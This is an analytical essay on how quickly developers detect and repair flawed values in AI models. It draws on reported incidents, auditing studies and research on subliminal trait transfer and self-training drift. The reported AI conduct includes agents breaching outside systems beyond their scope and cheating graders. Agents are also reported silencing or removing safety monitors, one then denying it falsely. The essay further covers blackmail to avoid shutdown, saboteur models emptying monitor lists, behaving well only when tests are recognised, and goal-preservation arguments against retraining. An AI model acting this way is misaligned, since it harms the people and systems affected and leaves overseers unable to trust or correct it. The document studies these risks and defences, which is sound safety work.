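The table records visible acts, but the correction window starts when a flaw arises. GPT-4o became sycophantic during training, some time before its release on 25 April. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In at least one run, the model had also probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on. The true lags are therefore longer than those in the table, by an unknown amount.

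Each of these acts also left a trace that someone could eventually find. A flawed value that has not yet affected a model's behaviour leaves no such trace, so finding it would take other methods, such as audits that examine the model's internals.

Undetected incidents are missing from the record, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. Suppose developers find half of all flaws after one month and the other half after two years. Someone looking at flaws introduced in the past six months would see only the quick discoveries and conclude that detection takes a month, when the true average is more than twelve months. The powerful agents in the 2026 incidents were all recent, so nobody has had time to observe a two-year lag in them. Developers have kept finding more cases as they looked further. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report another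 batch from September, and OpenAI is now searching its tests as far back as November 2025.

Not all the incidents reveal flawed values, either. Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the test, and Claude mostly took the real systems it found for part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation is fair, though it is also the more comfortable one for the company. The three-month lag is informative either way, because evidence of a model with worse motives would have been in the same unread transcripts.

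Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The warning signs in May and June fall outside that period, so their dates come from OpenAI alone.

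### Why more capable models may be harder to catch

A model may learn to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. If it also behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, exposure takes longer. Suppose a model acts on a flaw in a fraction *q* of ordinary runs, recognises a test with probability *a*, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Tests then show the flaw in a fraction *q*(1 − *a*) of runs, and the average number of test runs before it first appears is

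1 / (*q*(1 − *a*)).

| Chance that the model recognises a test | Average test runs before a one-in-a-thousand flaw appears |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 |

If a model spots half of all tests, a flawed value takes only twice as long to notice. But going from 90% to 99% makes the wait ten times longer, so a fairly small improvement in the model's ability to spot tests could cancel out a large increase in testing.

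Models already reason about whether their surroundings are real, and their conclusions can affect what they do. Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models. Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually realised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

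Mythos 5 behaved worse because it thought nothing real was at stake, but this left evidence that Anthropic could find in its records. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test is more worrying, since its transcript shows no problem.

Flawed values may also become harder to recognize. Developers learn much of what they know about why a model did something from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In the Hugging Face runs, the agents sometimes tried to trick the automated grader into accepting their solutions as honest. OpenAI says they were highly explicit about this in their chain of thought, and that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its monitors. It also found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

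This is reassuring only while monitors can read the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If later models write less down, or write it in a form that people struggle to follow, a complete log could still take a long time to interpret. Developers can't rely on asking the model either. On 6 October, an agent using GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, removed a safety monitor from code it was moving. It recognised that the new version lacked the monitor but left this out of its report. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), when someone asked whether the monitoring was still in place, the agent answered that it had not removed any running monitor. OpenAI calls that answer false, though it has not concluded that the agent meant to evade oversight.

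Some evidence points the other way. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped once it knew its target was real, as one would expect if training is making models better behaved as they become more capable. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents. Even if the trend is real, any flaws that remain after better training could take longer to find, because a flaw that shows up in fewer runs has a smaller *q*.

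### How far automated monitoring has got

Monitoring may improve along with the models. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's automated chain-of-thought monitoring focused on the coding agents its own staff used, and much less on training and tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the system since its expansion, which covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of Codex. Simple detectors look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

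OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the internet without permission. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. If those figures are typical, the time taken to notice this kind of behaviour has fallen from weeks to minutes.

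These two results may not be typical. Both come from OpenAI, and the replay tested the system on an incident that its designers had already studied in detail. OpenAI says that hindsight had improved its ability to find such behaviour. Neither result shows how often the monitors miss problems, which would matter more than how quickly they catch the others.

False alarms matter too, because people have to check them. If monitors read a billion runs and wrongly flag one in 100,000, they produce 10,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, checking them would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. A developer can hire more reviewers or make the monitors less sensitive, but reducing sensitivity brings back some of the lag.

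A fast alert is also useless if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened on 27 June. Responders in June needed a reason to stop the run, and OpenAI's new procedure tries to fix this by making a pause the default. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This may shorten detection lag more than better software would, provided that staff follow the procedure when a pause is expensive.

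Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. Three days before the Astra case, another OpenAI agent misread an instruction not to send messages and silenced a monitor's alerts. The monitor kept running and storing its findings, but nobody received them. Mynavi News reports that OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. Neither case had reached the severity level at which the system stops work automatically, and OpenAI has since enabled its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitors.

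The monitors are also better suited to some flaws than to others. OpenAI lists deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and destructive behaviour among the things they look for, and a reviewer can often recognise these in a single transcript. Sycophancy is harder to spot because one flattering answer may be reasonable. The flaw lies in how often the model flatters people, and about what. The goblins were similar, and OpenAI was not alarmed when it first counted them. A subtly flawed value might also be hard to recognise in a single transcript.

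Better monitoring would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. Catching the agent within an hour would have saved up to 54 of the 92 days. The other 38 went by while people investigated, wrote an email, found it in an inbox and passed the news upwards. Companies and governments can shorten that stage without slowing AI down. OpenAI has introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues, and The Straits Times reports that Kwon told the Australian hearing the company would support a legal duty to report breaches.

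Otherwise, a slower pace reduces how far AI advances during those 38 days, but not the number of days. With task length doubling every four months, 38 days is about 0.3 of a doubling. It would be 0.6 if METR's estimate for Anthropic carries over to task length, making the doubling time 2.1 months, and 0.1 if the doubling time were twelve months.

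## What can interpretability and retraining do about a flaw, and how quickly?

Once someone has recognised a flaw, how long it takes to repair depends on *correction capacity*, the tools, people and computing power available for finding and repairing flaws. Much of that capacity comes from retraining and from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. Researchers have started to measure both, mainly by planting flaws in models and seeing how well people or other AI systems can find and remove them.

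### How an audit proceeds

An alignment audit is a systematic search for goals and habits that a model's developers did not intend. It can shorten detection lag by finding a flaw before it causes an incident, and it can help with diagnosis afterwards. The auditor usually begins by talking to the model in many settings. If the model has learned to hide the flaw, conversation may not be enough, and the auditor can examine the model's internals.

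A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. People can't read these directly, so interpretability researchers build tools to translate them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into "features", many of which match a recognisable topic, such as government regulation. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain sentences. An auditor can also steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations and watching how its answers change.

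These tools only provide leads. The auditor has to turn a lead into a guess about the flaw and then test the guess. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated auditor that used interpretability tools to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by questioning the model.

The hard part is often getting from a lead to the right guess. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were very close to the actual flaw. But the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never looked for the cheating.

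### How often auditors find a planted flaw

Marks and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal that it did so, then asked four teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights (its internal numbers) and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

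A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent tended to stick to its first idea, so the researchers also ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, ranging from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

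*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that was closer to a real audit because some of the models had no planted flaw. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

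| Test | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, one hidden objective | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded |
| Bricken and colleagues, same objective | One AI agent | 13% of runs |
| Bricken and colleagues, same objective | Many agents, findings pooled | 42% of runs |
| Bricken and colleagues, ten planted behaviours | AI agent, with a human reviewing transcripts | 7 of 10 found |
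| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | AI agent, conversation only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | AI agent with the best tool | 58.0% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models only | AI agent, average across tools | 22.2% of runs |
| Treutlein and colleagues, three saboteurs | Automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 found |
| Treutlein and colleagues, five models | Automated auditor plus one human | All 5 classified correctly |

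It is hard to say how these rates would carry over to a real flaw. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. But allowing ten guesses is generous when nobody knows the right answer, because someone has to rule out up to nine false leads. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

The results also depend on how a model acquired its flaw. In AuditBench, the models that were easiest to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and agents caught it in 51.3% of runs on average. The hardest had learned from example conversations, followed by training that penalised them for admitting to the behaviour. No tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. Nobody knows which kind a flawed frontier model would resemble.

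On the easiest models, interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the agent slightly worse on models whose training had penalised admissions. The best tool gave the model many varied scraps of text to continue, which required no access to its internals. Interpretability can still help, since Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the game from Marks and colleagues. But a good tool is not enough if the auditor misreads its output or chases false leads.

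The saboteur test suggests that human attention is another constraint. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it was fixed. The automated auditor flagged nearly all such transcripts when it read them one at a time. But for two of the three saboteurs, it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report, and the human found it again by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Two hours is fast, but the researchers had not trained these models to hide what they were doing.

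### Reading what a model does not write down

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different way of reading a model's internals in *A global workspace in language models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, their method finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to output that word later. The patterns active at any moment then give a list of words that an auditor can read.

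The researchers edited these patterns to check that the model reasons with them. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active and the model answered 8. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", it answered 6.

The method has already helped in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active while it typed the false figures. In another model, which researchers had trained in a way that made it write subtly sabotaged code, the method found words like "secretly" and "fraud" even when the request was ordinary and the output looked normal. These individual cases show that the method can expose such problems, but not how often it would.

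The method can also only pick up concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or part of one. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, the model still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost mainly multi-step reasoning. The method therefore seems best suited to flaws that involve deliberate planning, such as a scheme to deceive someone. A flaw that works more like a habit, as the goblins did, might not show up in these patterns at all.

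### Fine-tuning, rollback and starting again

Once developers know what is wrong, they can train the existing model further, return to an earlier version or train a new one.

Further training, or fine-tuning, is usually the cheapest option. The developer gives the model examples of better behaviour, or rewards it for behaving better, and leaves most of what it has learned in place. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each fine-tuning attempt on a small model took about 30 minutes on a single GPU, the type of chip used for AI training. The main danger is that fine-tuning changes the behaviour only in situations like those in the examples.

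A rollback can be quick because the replacement already exists. OpenAI says withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update took about 24 hours once the company had decided to do it. The company didn't need to know exactly which part of the training had gone wrong. But a rollback also loses any other improvements made since the earlier version, and it fails if that version has the same flaw, which becomes more likely the longer the flaw went unnoticed.

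Retraining a frontier model from scratch takes months and roughly as much computing power as the original run. It is the most thorough option, but only if the developer has found the cause of the flaw. Otherwise the new model can have the same flaw, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins.

### How retraining can remove a symptom and leave the cause

Suppose a developer penalises a model every time it misbehaves in a test. The model can avoid the penalty by losing the disposition to misbehave, or by keeping it but not showing it in tests. Training rewards both equally, and the developer sees the same improved score in either case.

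Sheshadri and colleagues produced the second outcome on purpose. Their models often admitted to a planted behaviour when asked, which made them too easy to audit. So the researchers collected conversations in which a model had admitted it, rewrote the replies to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations. Admissions became much rarer, but the behaviour remained. A developer who penalised a model for voicing a bad goal, hoping to remove the goal, could accidentally do the same.

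Anthropic found a more natural example in a staged scenario where a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Earlier Claude models sometimes did so, but Sonnet 4.5 never did, so the flaw appeared to be fixed. Using the method of Gurnee and colleagues, researchers found that patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. When they switched those patterns off, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail too. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test.

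One response is to train against the internal signs of a flaw as well as the behaviour, but the model may then learn to avoid triggering the detector while keeping the flaw. In a gentler version, Anthropic trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model's dishonest behaviour during tasks became less common, and words like "honest" and "integrity" began to appear among its active internal patterns. This is encouraging because the training didn't target the behaviour directly. But training also changed what the patterns show, so they are no longer an independent check on that model. Developers would be wise to keep at least one method of inspection out of training so that they can use it to verify the result.

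Repairing one flaw can also make another worse. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to respond the same way however someone frames a request. It can reduce sycophancy, but Chen and colleagues note that it can also reinforce bad tendencies the model already has.

### Can AI systems do the repairs?

If AI could make repairs itself, repairs might get faster as AI improved. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that this is possible. They took ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, and assigned a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each. The agents could read the research literature and see one another's results. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it on a small open model, received a score from a separate program and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

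Several rules made it harder to get a good score without improving the model. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the overall score fell to zero if any safety test showed no improvement. They then checked the results on another test the agents did not know about, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

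The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to the hidden test in every case. But in two runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. At about $4 an hour per agent, 48 hours of work by five agents costs at most $960 in AI usage, not counting the GPUs.

For seven of these failures, 28 experienced safety researchers also devised methods, each spending up to eight hours on one failure. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It still shows how much fast feedback can help.

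In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In around 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score in simulated audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. This is the closest published case to an AI repairing its own successor. But the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

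The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid being caught.

### Why checking may remain slow

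All ten failures already had tests, so the agents could always measure their progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research lack such tests. For example, someone has to decide whether good results on honesty tests mean that a much more capable model will be honest when the stakes are real. Human judgement about such questions may be systematically wrong, and there are no known answers to check it against.

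The argument does not require the AI researchers to have bad intentions. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems may also make errors that no human would think to look for, such as naming a test file in a way that lets the model recognize it is being tested. The volume of work makes this worse, because reviewers under time pressure check less carefully.

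Even correct results can add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next model is safe. To put numbers on this, suppose the odds of safety start even and each paper doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 (2^10) to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth little more than one paper. The odds are then only about 2 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 33%. AI researchers with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

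Scientists usually correct such errors as later work exposes them, but a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may not get that chance. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) goes further and calls full automation of alignment research a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that does the research would itself be the last alignment work people did, so any mistake in it would carry over into everything that followed. If self-improvement goes ahead anyway, he thinks an automated process is better than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

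The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers can already measure, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on those that researchers can't. Together, the papers imply that AI will speed up some steps of a correction much more than others. Once a good test exists, searching for a training method that improves the score is already fast and cheap. Humans still have to judge whether the test measures the right thing, and faster AI does not obviously help with that.

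Feedback may also get slower. Sonnet 5 made its 50 attempts at about one every 70 minutes. Some failures might appear only after an agent has worked on a task for several days. If each attempt took three days to evaluate, 50 attempts in a row would take 150 days. Running them in parallel would save time, but each attempt could then draw less on the results of the others. Chen and colleagues worry that slow feedback could cause alignment to fall behind capability, where progress is easier to measure.

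### Withholding a model

A developer that can't repair a flaw in time can withhold the model from the public. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The case is reassuring in that the tests found a problem before release and the company gave up a product launch because of it. Withholding a model protects customers immediately and removes the pressure of a deadline, but it does not fix the flaw or its cause. It also offers little protection if the developer keeps using the model internally, and during recursive self-improvement the most consequential use of a model would be building the next one.

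### How long a repair takes

In the published cases, repair took anywhere from about a day to more than four months. The fastest was the GPT-4o rollback, which was possible because OpenAI had a better version ready and could skip the diagnosis. The slowest was the goblin problem. OpenAI took about four months to retire the personality behind it, and the problem continued after that.

| Step | Published figures | What is missing |
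|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Several months for the goblins | Any figure for a flaw that a model conceals |
| Changing the model | About 1 day (rollback), about 60 hours (fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues), months (training anew) | The time to repair a concealed flaw in a released frontier model |
| Verifying the result | 2 hours of human review for five models (Treutlein and colleagues) | The time to confirm that a flaw is gone and not just hidden |

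If task length doubles every four months, this range runs from less than a hundredth of a doubling to a full one. If it doubles every 2.1 months, the upper end is almost two doublings. The three-month correction time assumed in the earlier tables is therefore plausible for a flaw that needs a proper diagnosis, but much too long for one that a rollback can fix.

These figures also hold only if the repair works the first time. If each round of diagnosis, retraining and verification takes *k* months and succeeds with probability *s*, the average repair takes *k*/*s* months. For example, two-month rounds that succeed half the time give an average of four months. The formula applies only when verification catches failed repairs. If a failed repair passes its checks, the developer stops looking and a new detection lag begins. The chance of this is probably the most important missing number, and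 no developer appears to have published an estimate for a frontier model.

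## When does a flawed value become too hard to change?

A repair that takes four months works only if people can still correct the flaw by then. They could lose that ability in at least three ways. Successor models could inherit the flaw until no sound version remains to go back to, a capable model could resist correction, or people could come to depend on a system too heavily to withdraw it. How much a slowdown helps depends on whether the deadline for correction is a number of model generations, a level of capability or a date.

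### How a flaw passes to the next model

Developers already use models at many stages of building other models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a model gathers or writes its own training data, selects the best of it, trains on it and evaluates the result. Parts of this loop exist today. To build the training dataset FineWeb-Edu, researchers had a Llama model rate documents for educational value, then used the ratings to train a filter that chose which documents to keep. Any bias in those ratings could affect every model trained on the remaining text.

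The goblins reached GPT-5.5 partly through words that anyone could search for. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can also pass through text that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw out anything that isn't a number, then train a student model, a copy of the original, on the rest. The student sometimes develops the same preference for cats. Misalignment can pass in the same way, so a developer can't rely on filtering out text that looks bad.

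*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such a trait lasts. The researchers trained a small model to prefer owls, then built ten generations from it, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. When asked to choose an animal, the original model always mentioned owls. The first of the ten generations did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first generation, the trait lost about a tenth of its remaining strength per generation on average, and the losses got smaller.

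When the researchers removed the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction the owl training had produced. A tester who left out those instructions would have thought the trait was gone.

This kind of transfer is fragile, though. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three starting models because the filter let most of their output through. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. Most of these experiments train only an add-on because it takes less compute. Transfer may also fail when the teacher and student have different base models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters passed on part of this skill to students with the same base, but a student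 with a different base did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

But starting from a new base model does not guarantee that the flaw is gone. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites experiments in which traits passed between model families through ordinary training text, even after researchers had paraphrased all of it. Goals can also spread without training. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), one model leaves a goal in an agent's saved notes and a different model picks it up. For half of the model pairs tested, the goal was at least as effective after the switch.

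A model can also pass on a flaw by grading another model's answers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had student models write answers, while a misaligned teacher model only scored how likely it would have been to choose the same words. In one Llama model, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with 57.6% after training on filtered text written by the teacher. When the training used mathematics problems instead, the share was 24.5%. Developers therefore need to know the values of the models that grade training answers as well as those that write them.

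### Does an inherited flaw fade or grow?

If flaws fade from one generation to the next, inheritance may never make them too hard to change, because later models will be easier to correct. If flaws grow, the number of generations matters a great deal.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or misanthropy, and trained each generation on the outputs of the last. When every generation started again from the original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In one version of this experiment, they grew in only 12 of 270 trials. But traits often grew from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme, when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its latest answers over the original model's.

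Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, also kept training the same model. They started with models that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests, and had each model answer them with a harmless cue added, such as the word "Excellent". They then trained it to give the same answers without the cue, and repeated the process. At its worst, one model complied with 97% of the harmful requests in a separate test, up from 31%, although its mathematics and instruction-following had not declined. The effect was stronger in larger models. It did not appear with randomly chosen harmless requests, so ordinary self-training may be safer than the 97% figure suggests.

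Together, the two results suggest that changes are most likely to build up when each round starts from the weights the last one produced. Restarting from a clean base would give some protection, but retraining a frontier model from scratch takes months, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to skip it.

A flaw that grows slowly could also be dangerous. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that losing 1% of a model's safety compliance per generation, too little to raise an alarm, compounds to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. This figure is calculated (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6), not measured. At one generation every three months, reaching it would take over twelve years, but at one a week it would take less than a year.

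Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift directly. They put a small open model through up to 20 rounds of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks, and calculated a drift index from changes in the meaning, wording, format and statistical make-up of its answers. Average drift rose slightly over the rounds and was between 0.32 and 0.35, depending on the type of task, below the 0.44 they treated as critical. Scores improved by 18.3% on coding tasks but by only 3.8% on truthfulness tasks. All 170 violations of the researchers' constraints came from the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

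The average offers little reassurance. The index measures changes in answers, which may be a poor measure of values, and each round improved work on a single task rather than producing a new model. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled down before the limit.

Competition between AI models could add to the drift. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which being aligned puts a system at a disadvantage. If people offer nothing in return that favours aligned systems, these become less common relative to self-directed ones, and the shift is faster when more AI generations fit into one human generation. People can reverse the trend later, but the longer they wait, the longer recovery can take. Testing each generation doesn't necessarily solve this, since it also favours models that are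 good at passing tests. In the simulations of *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), no single measure kept deceptive traits from taking over without a large loss in performance, but combining better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models did.

Anthropic's warning that rare misalignment could compound is therefore plausible, but the experiments support it only under some kinds of training. Even then, developers can correct an inherited flaw as long as they have a sound earlier model to return to. But returning to that model sacrifices more capability with each new generation, and at some point nobody would agree to it. If each generation doubles the length of task a model can complete, going back five generations means accepting a model that can handle tasks only 1/32 as long.

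### Why a model might resist correction

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve it. Suppose an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and its developers plan to retrain it to want staples. After retraining, it would make staples, so there would be fewer paperclips. The agent judges this outcome by its current goal, so it has a reason to avoid retraining.

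This gives the agent a reason to resist, but not always a sufficient one. Let *V* be how well its goal turns out if it keeps the goal, and *W* how well the goal turns out if it is retrained. If resistance succeeds with probability *s* and has an expected cost *c*, including the risk of getting caught, resisting makes sense only when

*s*(*V* − *W*) > *c*.

For *V* to be much larger than *W*, the agent must care about what happens after the retraining, and its goal must be fairly stable across situations. A habit like mentioning goblins is not such a goal. The agent must also know that retraining is coming and understand its effects. If the agent's goal includes accepting correction, *V* may be no larger than *W*, and the agent then has no reason to resist under this argument. In experiments, some models have acted to keep their goals or values, mostly in staged situations that gave them both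 a motive and an opportunity.

Resistance need not be dramatic. A model could simply behave well during training so that developers see nothing to fix.

On this route, the window closes when models become capable enough to foresee and evade changes to their goals. The level of capability required isn't fixed. A model can do less to protect its goal if it can't access its own weights or its successor's training, and better monitoring raises *c*. Developers could therefore keep the window open by restricting models' access, even as their abilities grow.

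If a flawed value becomes too hard to change after a certain number of capability doublings, making each doubling take twice as long gives people twice as much time to correct it. Slower progress also gives a model that can already resist correction more time to find an opportunity to do so, which offsets part of this gain. Extra time at that level is therefore useful only if people spend it finding the flaw. If the model has a 1% chance each month of finding an opportunity, for example, the total chance is about 4% over four months and about 11% over twelve.

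### When people can't do without a system

An organisation can withdraw a flawed system if it can replace the system before its absence causes unacceptable harm. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day, and so far there is no well-known case of a developer being unable to withdraw a frontier model.

However, AI companies show early signs of dependence on their own models. In Anthropic's collection of staff comments, one employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged. If Anthropic had to withdraw every version of Claude, it would lose the system that writes most of its new code and one of the main checks on that code.

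Withdrawing a single version is much easier than giving up AI altogether, because an older version can take over. Dependence on AI is therefore most dangerous when new models inherit flaws from earlier ones. If every available model has the same flaw, the organisation has to either keep using a flawed model or do without AI.

Part of this dependence builds up with calendar time, as people forget skills, leave their jobs and redesign their work around the system. If 15% of the staff who could do a job without AI left each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in a little over four years. Slowing AI improvement would not delay this loss, but the system people were stuck with by then would be less capable and probably easier to oversee. Organisations can delay the loss by keeping some people in practice.

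People may also keep a system because they no longer understand it well enough to object. This risk depends more on the system's capability than on time. Conitzer worries that people could remain formally in charge of self-improvement but approve each step because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system's argument about its even more capable successor.

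In his most extreme scenario, the AI thinks in concepts that people can't grasp. Even a well-meaning system could not get useful feedback from them, just as an owner can't usefully ask a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Slower self-improvement would delay this scenario, but people would not necessarily understand the system any better when it happened.

Competition can make withdrawal even harder. Conitzer analyses two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, and the same payoffs apply to stopping it. Suppose each party gains 1 from running the process, and both suffer damage of 1.5 if anyone runs it. If both run it, each ends up with −0.5. A party that stops alone gets −1.5, because it suffers the damage without the benefit, so neither wants to stop first. If both stop, each gets 0 and neither would gain by restarting alone, so they only need to coordinate. But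 if each process does 0.75 of damage to both parties and the damage adds up, restarting alone does pay, and the parties face a prisoner's dilemma.

### Could good models correct their successors?

Everything that lets a model pass on bad values could also let it pass on good ones. Omohundro's argument applies to good values too, since a model that cares about people has a reason to make sure its successor does. Anthropic thinks models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they can't find any.

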